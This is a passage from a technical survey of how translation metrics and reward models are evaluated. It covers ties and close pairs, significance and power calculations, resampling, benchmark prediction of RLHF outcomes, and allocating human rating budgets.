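Another approach is to give small differences less weight, as Pearson's correlation does, but computing it over a whole test set mixes translations of easy and hard sentences. Perrella and colleagues trained a dummy metric that was given only the source text. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the human scores, compared with 0.45 for GEMBA-MQM, because it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, the dummy metric's correlation was zero and GEMBA-MQM tied for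 first place.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, combine the two ideas. For every pair of translations of the same segment, they take the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric's scores, then calculate a single Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences. A pair that differs by several major errors therefore affects the result much more than a pair that differs by one minor punctuation error.

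Pairwise Difference Pearson ranks some evaluators differently from calibrated accuracy. On the 2024 English–German data, a dummy metric that takes only the translation as input, and so can measure little beyond fluency, fell from sixth of 26 under calibrated accuracy to 16th under the new measure. On the 2023 English–German data, the second and third rounds of human MQM ratings rose from fifth and eighth to first and second. Some of the metrics' lead over human raters therefore depends on giving tiny differences the same weight as large ones.

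DiIanni and Deutsch treat the higher rank their measure gives human raters as evidence for it, because they assume that people judge better than metrics. But a comparison between raters and metrics is supposed to test that assumption, so the rank can't settle which measure is right. In a separate experiment, they built an ideal detector for each type of MQM error and checked which detectors scored highest under each measure. Scores under the new measure followed the average severity of an error type more closely (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for calibrated accuracy), while calibrated accuracy followed the number of errors more closely (0.66 against 0.40). The two measures had similar correlations, 0.88 and 0.90, with the total penalty from each error type, which combines severity and number.

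The new measure was also more robust when the researchers added random noise to the scores, as one would expect if noise does most of its damage in close pairs. But one extreme score can distort the measure.

Whole systems almost never tie exactly, because each system's score is an average over many segments, but two systems can still be too close to separate. In these cases, *soft pairwise accuracy*, the comparison of p-values described in the previous section, gives a metric most of the credit even if it puts the wrong system slightly ahead. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that WMT used soft pairwise accuracy as an official system-level measure in 2024 and 2025.

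Lavie and colleagues still used calibrated accuracy for single segments in 2025, so the objections to it apply to those results. The first task at WMT26 is to detect and mark the errors in each segment. If scores are computed from these marks, two translations with no marked errors tie exactly. Ranking evaluators by calibrated accuracy would again favour those with finer scales.

### Close pairs in preference data

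Preference raters also find it hard to choose between responses of nearly equal quality, and Meta's data for Llama 2, a 2023 language model, show the effect on reward model accuracy. Raters chose one of two responses and said how much better it was. The table shows how often each of Meta's reward models agreed with the raters' choices on its own kind of data.

| Rater's verdict on the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
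|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

In the "unsure" row, neither model did much better than guessing, probably because of both the labels and the models. Raters who hesitate may choose almost at random, which no model could predict, and a small real difference is harder for a model to detect. The table alone doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

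As in translation, close pairs became more common as the systems improved. Meta collected its comparisons in 14 batches and used newer versions of Llama 2 to write the responses in later batches. The share of "negligibly better, or unsure" verdicts rose sharply over time. A reward model tested on later batches could therefore have lower accuracy without being worse.

A developer who reported accuracy only on strong preferences could publish 81% for the helpfulness model instead of 63%. Both figures are correct, but 63% is how often the model predicts a rater's choice, while 81% is how often it does so when the rater found the difference obvious.

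WMT used to make a similar selection by testing metrics only on pairs whose crowd scores differed by at least 25 points. In the earlier example of translation scores with a reliability of 0.6, this rule keeps about 38% of randomly drawn pairs if quality and error both follow bell curves. Under the same assumption, single scores correctly order 78% of all pairs and 94% of the pairs kept, so the rule would raise a perfect evaluator's measured accuracy by 16 percentage points.

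The rule made the labels cleaner, but it also removed the cases that matter most when people compare two good systems. Some bad labels still remain, because a careless rater who gives a good translation 10 points creates a large gap, and that pair stays in the test.

Developers still exclude ties when they validate reward models. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked two reward models against human votes on chatbot responses, using only pairs for which people had picked a winner. On everyday requests, the paper's own model agreed with the votes 74.2% of the time and a public model 59.6%. If 30% of the original votes had been ties and these were counted, a reward model that never gives equal scores would get all of them wrong, and the 74.2% would fall to 0.7 × 74.2, or about 52%.

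In their main analysis, which ranks language models, Li and colleagues also drop pairs according to the reward model's own scores, treating the 15% with the smallest gaps as ties. This filter barely affected the fit. Accuracy on the same held-out coding pairs was 77.8% with it and 77.7% without it. But those held-out pairs also exclude the ones the reward model scored as close, and the "correct" answers come from the reward model, so the figures don't show how well people's close decisions can be predicted. Filtering by an evaluator's own scores generally exempts it from being tested on the pairs it separates least clearly, much as τ₁₃ does by ignoring a metric's ties.

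### When two evaluators swap places

Dropping close pairs can also change which evaluator scores higher. Suppose people have judged 1,000 pairs. Evaluator A nearly always picks a winner, while Evaluator B often calls a tie.

| Raters' verdict | Pairs | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly better | 400 | 370 | 340 |
| One slightly better | 300 | 180 | 150 |
| Tie | 300 | 30 | 180 |
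| **All pairs** | **1,000** | **58.0%** | **67.0%** |
| **Without ties** | **700** | **78.6%** | **70.0%** |
| **Clear preferences only** | **400** | **92.5%** | **85.0%** |

B leads by 9 points on all pairs, but A leads by almost as much when ties are excluded. Giving A a threshold would let it identify more ties, but it would then miss some slight preferences.

Which evaluator is better depends on the job. A developer who wants the best of several responses should choose A, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good responses A picks. Someone checking whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one may prefer B, since A picks a winner in 90% of the pairs where raters saw no difference. Publishing accuracy separately for clear preferences, slight preferences and ties, with the number of pairs in each group, would let both decide.

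### Ties in reward model benchmarks

Early reward model benchmarks did not allow for ties. RewardBench (2024) counts a prediction as correct if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2 mostly asks a model to find the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. But one of its six parts, called Ties, has prompts with several correct answers.

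Malik and colleagues score this part on two conditions. For a prompt such as "Name a prime number below 10", every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

| Answer | Reward from model A | Reward from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
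| 9 (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both models score the three primes higher than the wrong answer, 9. Model A's scores for the primes are within 0.5 points of one another and at least 1.5 above its score for 9, so it meets both conditions. Model B's scores for the primes are 4 points apart, but the lowest is only 0.5 above its score for 9, so it fails the second. A language model trained with model B's rewards would gain more reward by always answering "2" than by learning that 9 isn't prime.

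This test needs no threshold because it compares one gap between rewards with another from the same model, so multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't change the result. It also avoids rater noise, since the answers are either right or wrong. But because it uses only such answers, it doesn't measure whether a reward model gives similar scores to two essays that readers like equally.

The Ties part contains about 5% of the benchmark's prompts but makes up a sixth of the official score, which is a plain average of the six parts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests AI judges, leaves Ties out because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method. This reduces the benchmark from 1,865 prompts to 1,763. A model that scored 80 on each of the other five parts and 50 on Ties would score 75 officially and 80 without Ties.

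## How much data it takes to tell two evaluators apart

Two evaluators can come out of a test in the wrong order by chance, even when everyone agrees on how to score them. A meta-evaluation usually depends on three samples:

- the *items*, because another set of texts or prompts would contain other difficult cases
- the *systems* whose outputs the evaluators judge, because an evaluator may suit this year's systems better than next year's
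- the *raters*, because another panel would make other mistakes and might want different things

Adding more sentences doesn't make up for having too few systems. Another 10,000 sentences would make each system's average score more precise, but a system-level correlation over 12 systems would still have only 12 data points.

### A power calculation for preference pairs

Suppose evaluator A picks the better response in 76% of pairs, evaluator B does so in 74%, and they pick different responses in 20%. The pairs where they agree don't help tell them apart, because both are right or both are wrong. When they disagree, A is right on 11% of all pairs and B on 9%.

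McNemar's test uses only these two counts. If a is the number of pairs where only A is right and b the number where only B is right, then

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 500 pairs, the expected counts are 55 and 45, which give a χ² of only 1. With 3,900 pairs they are 429 and 351, which give 7.8. The expected value has to be well above 3.84 because the actual counts vary from one sample to the next.

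*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of pairs needed for that is about

n = 7.85 × d / g²,

where d is the share of pairs on which the evaluators differ and g is the gap in accuracy. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. In the example, n is 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.02², or about 3,900.

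Noisy labels shrink the gap from g to (2q − 1)g, where q is the probability that a label is right. They leave d unchanged, because the evaluators' choices don't depend on the label. The number of pairs needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(2q − 1)², which equals 1/(2A − 1), where A is the agreement rate between two raters. At 73% agreement, the example needs about 8,500 pairs.

| True gap in accuracy | Perfect labels | 73% agreement | 63% agreement |
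|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 630 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 8,500 | 15,100 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 34,100 | 60,400 |

The table assumes that the evaluators differ on 20% of pairs, that each pair has one label and no ties, and that pairs are independent. Several pairs from one prompt would provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. The table also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the evaluators chose.

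Uneven noise can greatly change the number of pairs needed. Suppose half the pairs have perfect labels and the other half have labels that are right 70% of the time, so that raters agree on 79% of pairs overall. The comparison still needs 3,900 pairs if A's whole advantage lies in the clean half, but about 24,500 if it lies in the noisy half. The formula for uniform noise gives 6,800 in both cases.

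Testing both evaluators on the same pairs greatly reduces the data needed. With separate sets of pairs and perfect labels, detecting the 2-point gap would take about 7,500 pairs for each evaluator. A gap of a given size is also easier to detect when the evaluators agree on most pairs. If two versions of one reward model differ on only 5% of pairs, about 980 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point gap.

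Many test sets are too small to detect such gaps. LegalRewardBench has 1,331 pairs, and a check of some of them found about 80% agreement. If its labels are that noisy throughout and two reward models differ on 20% of pairs, the smallest true gap the test set could detect with 80% power is about 4.4 points.

### Lucky winners

A small test can also exaggerate the differences it finds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which two models differ by 2 points and disagree on 10% of items. With 500 items, the power is only about 25%. An observed 2-point difference would not be significant, so the test reaches significance only when chance inflates the gap, and significant results overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

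Card and colleagues examined 57 claimed improvements on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power. In a survey of papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of the human evaluation experiments used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common design. Simulations based on larger datasets suggested that 100 items with three raters usually have too little power unless the systems differ by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

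### Ten systems are a small sample

The shortage of data is worse at the system level, where each system contributes only one data point. By the standard formula, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.98 with ten systems and 0.72 to 0.97 with fifteen. With four systems, the interval runs from −0.45 to almost 1.

That formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and a single very bad system breaks the assumption. Suppose a metric's scores for nine systems are uncorrelated with the human scores. If both the metric and the raters put a tenth system six standard deviations below the average of the others, the correlation over all ten is 0.78, even though the metric can't rank the other nine.

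Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found such cases in WMT's 2019 results. They measured how far each system's human score was from the median and removed systems that were unusually far from it. The table shows Pearson correlations before and after the removal. YiSi-2, unlike BLEU and YiSi-1, compares a translation with the source text.

| Language pair | Systems removed | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
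|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English–Russian | 1 of 12 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

With all 22 English–German systems included, BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1, and YiSi-2 looked useful. Without the two outliers, YiSi-2's scores had no relation to the human scores. Outliers can also make a metric look worse, as YiSi-2's Gujarati–English result shows. It isn't always right to exclude them, because giving a terrible system a high score is a serious error for a metric.

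The same analysis casts doubt on an earlier finding that metrics fail on the best systems. WMT's organisers had noticed that correlations often fell when they kept only the top few systems. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for every group of four neighbouring systems across the whole ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Correlations were similarly unstable at every level of quality, so small samples of similar systems may explain the drop at the top.

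### Resampling systems and items

Researchers can measure this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which builds many artificial datasets from the real one. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) arrange the scores in a grid with a row for each system and a column for each input text. They draw rows at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original grid, then do the same with the columns and recalculate the correlation. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

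Resampling only the inputs treats the systems as fixed, so the interval describes how a metric would perform on new texts from the same systems. To find out which method also works for new systems, the researchers split three summarisation datasets in half by both system and input. They calculated a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation in the other. A good method's intervals should contain that correlation about 95% of the time.

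| What the method resamples | 58 systems | 25 systems | 16 systems (SummEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 68% | 70% |
| Systems only | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 94% | 98% |

Resampling only the inputs did worst, so the choice of systems added more uncertainty than the choice of inputs. Resampling both gave very wide intervals. On SummEval, the interval for the Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 may therefore put 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

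Even these intervals leave out some of the uncertainty about raters. Resampling the texts captures rating errors that vary from text to text, but the same three experts rated every SummEval summary, so their shared preferences affect every resample. Average coherence ratings from the dataset's expert and crowd panels were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that a new panel could change a metric's result more than new texts would.

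Overlapping intervals don't show that two metrics are equally good, because both correlations use the same human scores. A *paired permutation test* compares the metrics directly:

1. Put both metrics' scores on the same scale.
2. For each summary, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two metrics' scores.
3. Recalculate the difference between the metrics' correlations with the human scores.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

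If two evaluators are equally good, swapping their scores should make no systematic difference. When they are compared by accuracy on preference pairs, a swap matters only where they disagree. If they disagree on ten pairs and evaluator A is right on eight, the p-value is the chance of at least eight heads in ten fair coin tosses, or 5.5%.

Deutsch and colleagues measured how often different significance tests could distinguish a ROUGE metric from damaged copies of itself that used only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference most often. At system level, a paired bootstrap and Williams' test, which WMT had used for years, almost never did. Williams' test works better when correlations are high. It found a significant difference between 81 of 231 pairs of metrics in WMT's 2019 German–English data, but only 3 when the researchers lowered the average correlation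 from 0.9 to 0.6.

The simulation measured how often each test found a real difference, but not how often it found one that didn't exist. The test that swaps summaries one by one also treats a metric's errors as unrelated, although a metric may overrate everything one system writes. Its results may therefore apply less well to new systems than its power suggests.

Gao and colleagues used the same test to compare how well different kinds of correlation separate evaluators, with 32 evaluators and 30 sets of human scores. System-level correlations separated them worst and gave the least stable rankings when the researchers split the inputs in half. Pearson's correlation over all the individual scores separated them best and gave the most stable rankings. But the source-only dummy metric described earlier also scored well on that correlation, so a correlation can separate evaluators clearly for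 the wrong reason.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

In 2021, partly because of outliers, WMT switched from ranking metrics by system-level Pearson correlation to ranking them by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the raters do. This limits the effect of one terrible system, but it counts a swap between two nearly equal systems as a full mistake.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), the comparison of p-values described earlier, to fix this:

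SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |pₕ − pₘ|).

Here pₕ is a one-sided p-value for the first system being better according to the human scores, and pₘ is the same for the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 that it is worse, and 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two. Each p-value comes from a paired permutation test that randomly swaps the two systems' scores for each sentence.

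| pₕ | pₘ | Pairwise accuracy | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

Pairwise accuracy can also take only a limited number of values. The 14 English–German systems in WMT's 2022 data form 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics had only 11 different accuracies, with five metrics tied on one value. Under SPA, all 21 had different scores.

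Across six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues found that SPA produced 31% more significant differences between metrics than pairwise accuracy on average, and 40% more clusters. Overall, SPA separated 76% of metric pairs, compared with 59% for pairwise accuracy. SPA rankings also changed less when the researchers removed some of the systems. But the significance test treated the systems as fixed, so some of the extra differences may not hold for new systems.

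A metric's SPA score also depends on how many human ratings the organisers collected. Suppose one system is better than another, but the raters judged so few sentences that pₕ is 0.30. A metric that correctly gives a pₘ of 0.001 scores only 0.70. If more ratings brought pₕ down to 0.01, the same metric would score 0.99. SPA therefore penalises a metric for showing a clearer difference between systems than the human ratings do, even when the difference is real.

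### When a metric beats a small human evaluation

A metric's scores are often less noisy than human scores. Suppose two translation systems differ by 2 points and single human scores have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 independent ratings per system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the worse system gets the higher average 29% of the time. A metric's error in estimating the difference might have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, however many sentences it scores. It would then pick the wrong system about 9% of the time, and the human evaluation would need about 560 ratings per system to match that error rate.

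Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared automatic metrics with human judgments using WMT data on 1,324 pairs of systems from 2016 to 2019. On average, BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference using a language model's representations of words, picked the better system as reliably as 600 human judgments per system. They also calculated that BERTScore was as reliable as about 300 judgments per system from a "perfect annotator", who gives each translation exactly the score that the average crowd rater would.

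Even a perfect annotator would have to judge many sentences to tell two systems apart, because a system translates some sentences better than others. Wei and Jia calculated that reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 such judgments. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

More data would not have brought the metrics much closer to the human rankings, because most of their disagreement came from bias, meaning they consistently favoured the wrong system. BERTScore disagreed with WMT's human ranking on 10.2% of system pairs, and bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this. For summaries, ROUGE disagreed with the human ranking on 29.6% of pairs, nearly all because of bias.

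These results use the average crowd rating as the correct answer, but WMT's raters undervalued human translations. A metric with little bias by this standard may therefore have the same errors as the crowd. The 600-judgment figure is also an average over easy and hard pairs, so a metric could do much worse on a particular pair of close systems.

### Predicting the results of training

Researchers can also test a reward model by checking whether the language model trained with it improves. Each result requires a full training run, so the samples are very small.

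Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used the response it scored highest as the chosen response and another as the rejected one, then trained a copy on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine copies and three unmodified models.

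Plain accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the results best. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the results. Training depends on comparisons between single responses, and a ranking of chatbots averages over those comparisons. A reward model's score in its weaker categories of prompt was often more informative than its average score, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weakness. For these strong reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

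The benchmark's main correlation was 0.77, but with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The two main charts cover 74 combinations, 25 of benchmark and measure and 49 of prompt category and measure. If none were related to the outcome, about two would still have a correlation above 0.67 by chance.

The copies' scores were close, ranging from 1,172 to 1,216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual scale for such scores, that 44-point gap means the best copy would beat the worst in 56% of votes. The four lowest copies were indistinguishable from the original model, which scored 1,178.

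The choice of outcome can even reverse the order of the reward models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained the same base model with several reward models, four of which appear to match ones in the Arena experiment. It measured the results with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use AI judges.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
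|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1,204 | 48.6 | 45.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 1,176 | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Skywork 27B | 1,173 | 50.6 | 39.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1,173 | 51.7 | 37.3 |
| No further training | 1,178 | 23.7 | 42.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank the four reward models in exactly opposite orders, so a benchmark that perfectly predicted one ranking would get every pair wrong on the other.

Newer studies find that benchmark scores predict training results only roughly. Malik and colleagues trained language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Low scores on RewardBench 2 gave a rough warning of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. It mattered more whether the reward model was built from the same base model as the one being trained. When it wasn't, even a top-scoring reward model often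 failed to help.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the language model towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths much more stable. Accuracy on fixed pairs may not reveal this problem, because it appears only once a language model is trained to maximize the reward.

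*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which is what six reward models without ties would produce. With six, a correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant, so these figures can't show that any of the three benchmarks works, or that one is better than another.

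*Best-of-N* is an outcome that takes less compute to measure, because a reward model picks the best of several responses without any training. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers to coding and mathematics problems, using responses from one language model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used best-of-N to compare 20 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.77 would have an interval of about 0.50 to 0.90. But the language model can't learn to exploit the reward model during best-of-N, so this test can miss failures like the longer answers in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

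## Getting more reliable labels from a fixed budget

With money for 900 ratings, a team could have one person rate each of 900 outputs or three people rate each of 300. The better choice depends on what the ratings are for.

### More items or more raters

Suppose that the quality of a system's outputs has a variance of σ²_Q, and that each rating adds an independent error with a variance of σ²_E. If n items get k ratings each, the variance of the system's average score is

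σ²_Q / n + σ²_E / (nk) = (kσ²_Q + σ²_E) / B,

where B is the total number of ratings, n × k. With B fixed, every extra rating per item makes the average less precise, because it takes the place of a new item. The table uses the earlier example, with a variance of 240 for quality and 160 for error.

| 900 ratings | Standard error of the system's average | Typical error in one item's score | Margin of error for the noise estimate |
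|---|---|---|---|
| 900 items, 1 rating each | 0.67 | 13 | No estimate possible |
| 450 items, 2 ratings each | 0.84 | 9 | ±13% |
| 300 items, 3 ratings each | 0.99 | 7 | ±11% |

Ranking systems requires precise averages, so the budget is better spent on rating more items. Scoring single outputs requires more raters per item, because ratings of other items don't make an item's own score more accurate. Measuring rater noise requires at least two ratings of some items, but not all. In the WMT26 human evaluation data, for example, 19.2% of segment-system combinations have more than one annotation, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

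New items can also cost money to prepare. With the variances above, a second rating per item makes a system's average more reliable for the same budget only if preparing a new item costs more than three times as much as a rating. When two systems translate the same texts, difficulty that affects both cancels out. This makes new items less valuable, but they are still better than second ratings if they cost nothing to prepare. Even with one rating per item, several raters should share the work, because a single rater's habits would affect every score.

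Single labels are also efficient for comparing two learned evaluators. In the earlier example with 73% agreement, detecting a 2-point gap took about 8,500 pairs with one label each. If all pairs are equally hard, using a majority vote of three labels per pair would reduce this to about 5,300 pairs but require about 15,800 labels.

### How many ratings a ranking needs

Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller studies from their MQM data and checked how closely each one reproduced the system ranking from the full data. They aimed for an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9, which puts about 95% of system pairs in the same order. This took 951 ratings per system for English-to-German and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English, where the machine systems were closer in quality and the raters agreed less.

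The simulated studies used three consecutive sentences per document and one rating per sentence. At that rate, 3,720 ratings would require 1,240 documents, but the real test set had 155. The estimates also treat the full data as correct, although the same six raters produced all of it. They therefore show how soon a ranking stabilizes, though the stable ranking may still be wrong.

With a budget of 900 ratings, taking three sentences from each of many documents gave better rankings than taking longer passages from fewer documents. Sentences in the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard. If their scores correlate at 0.2, ten sentences from one document give about as much information as 3.6 unrelated ones. Raters can still read the surrounding text without scoring it.

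### Who should rate what

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, asked how to assign the work so that a repeat of the study would give the same ranking. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of WMT's 2022 translations, with three professionals per segment, and drew simulated studies from them. Their measure is

stable ranking probability = ordered pairs of studies that pass / all ordered pairs.

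A pair of studies passes if every significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. Suppose the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C than D. If the second puts A ahead of B but D ahead of C, the pair fails, with no partial credit. The measure has a weakness, because a pair passes automatically when the first study is too small to find any significant differences. However, Riley and colleagues reached the same recommendations using about a dozen other measures, including average Kendall correlation.

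The most useful step was to give all systems' translations of a document to the same rater, so that the rater's harshness or taste affected all the systems alike. For English-to-German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without any such rule. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less.

One rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents, as the variance formula predicts. Converting scores to z-scores helped a little when the same rater judged all the systems, and helped more when raters had seen different mixtures of systems.

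Dividing documents equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English-to-German, but giving most of them to a few raters worked better for English-to-Chinese. The English-to-Chinese raters agreed less about single documents (a Kendall correlation of 0.29, against 0.40 for English-to-German) but more about the overall ranking (0.85 against 0.69), so each of them had to rate many documents to produce a stable ranking. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training to reduce differences between raters. They also warn that a more stable ranking can be less accurate, as when a study always uses the same biased rater.

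### Protocols that raise agreement

Several newer protocols are designed to get more from each hour of a rater's time. The table compares each one with the protocol its developers tested it against. Where there are two agreement figures, the first is for Chinese-to-English and the second for English-to-German.

| Protocol | Compared with | Time or cost | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
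| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | MQM | 49 → 34 seconds per segment | Pearson 0.28 → 0.48 |
| ESA with errors already marked by a machine | ESA | 58 → 52 seconds per segment | Spearman 0.38 → 0.53 |
| MQM with a second pass | MQM with one pass | A second round of annotation | Same verdict 53% → 57%; 57% → 65% |
| Side-by-side MQM | MQM | Not given | Alpha 0.22 → 0.25; 0.23 → 0.36 |
| Side-by-side ranking, no error marks | MQM | About a third cheaper | Alpha 0.22 → 0.24; 0.23 → 0.24 |
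| Contrastive ESA, three translations at once | One at a time | 78 → 54 seconds per segment | Average gap 20 → 17 points |

Agreement can rise because raters notice more of the real errors, or because something on the screen pushes them all towards the same answer. Researchers can better distinguish the two by checking whether raters catch planted errors and whether agreement also rises between raters who saw different prompts or marks.

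**Error Span Annotation (ESA)** drops MQM's error categories and has raters choose the score themselves. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid a flaw in the MQM formula, which doubles the penalty if a text and its errors are repeated. In their test on English-to-German translations, an ESA segment cost about a third as much as an MQM segment, partly because the MQM annotators earned twice the hourly wage.

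The agreement figures are biased in ESA's favor. The ESA figure comes from comparing two groups that used the same interface, while the MQM figure comes from comparing a new group with WMT's earlier raters, who used a different interface and marked over six times as many errors. The ESA raters also agreed less with their own scores from two months earlier (0.40) than the two ESA groups agreed with each other (0.48), though one would expect the reverse on comparable items.

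Planted errors give better evidence. When part of a translation was replaced with random words, ESA raters scored the intact version higher 86% of the time, against 78% for MQM raters. But MQM raters marked the random words as an error 76% of the time, against 56% for ESA raters. ESA therefore seems to produce sound scores more cheaply, but with less complete lists of errors. Both protocols put about 95% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM ratings.

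In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), raters corrected error marks made by GEMBA, an evaluator that used the now outdated GPT-4. Agreement on scores calculated from the marks rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but the researchers attribute this to the shared starting point. Agreement on the scores raters chose themselves also rose, but those scores are harder to interpret because the same highlighted errors had influenced every rater.

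Raters who were shown GEMBA's marks still looked for errors themselves. They marked 71% of the planted errors that GEMBA had missed, compared with 56% without assistance, but they gave the damaged version a lower score only 76% of the time, compared with 86% without assistance. GEMBA alone produced more consistent rankings from small samples than unaided ESA raters did, simply because it works as a single, unchanging rater. Zouhar and colleagues advise against using the assisted labels to test metrics, because those labels favour the metric that supplied the marks.

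In the 2025 re-annotation study by Riley and colleagues, agreement between two separate groups of raters rose after both had made a second pass, probably because raters found errors they had missed the first time. Comparing separate groups reduces the risk of anchoring, because their labels can't agree as a result of one rater copying the other's marks.

Starting from a machine's marks also brought raters' labels closer to the twice-checked human labels in nearly every comparison, and took 2% to 12% less time than starting without any marks. Some raters had accepted false marks, however, so anchoring remains a risk. The study compares the second pass only with a single pass. For a fixed budget, it should also be compared with an independent second rating, because averaging two ratings raises agreement too.

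A rater who sees two translations side by side can apply the same standard to both. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, when two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently 27% of the time under ordinary MQM and 68% of the time side by side. For English-to-German, the rates were 45% and 79%. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that had not appeared together, so the improvement did not come only from raters copying marks from one translation to the other.

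This improvement was in each rater's consistency with their own ratings, while agreement between raters rose much less. The ordinary MQM ratings were also a year older, so practice may explain part of the gain. Side-by-side ranking without error marks gave nearly the same order of systems at lower cost but produced more ties.

Consistent labels matter for training too. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, says that an error detector trained only on human labels barely beat the baseline. The developers suspected inconsistent annotation and switched to labels from a strong AI judge, though these labels would pass on the judge's errors.

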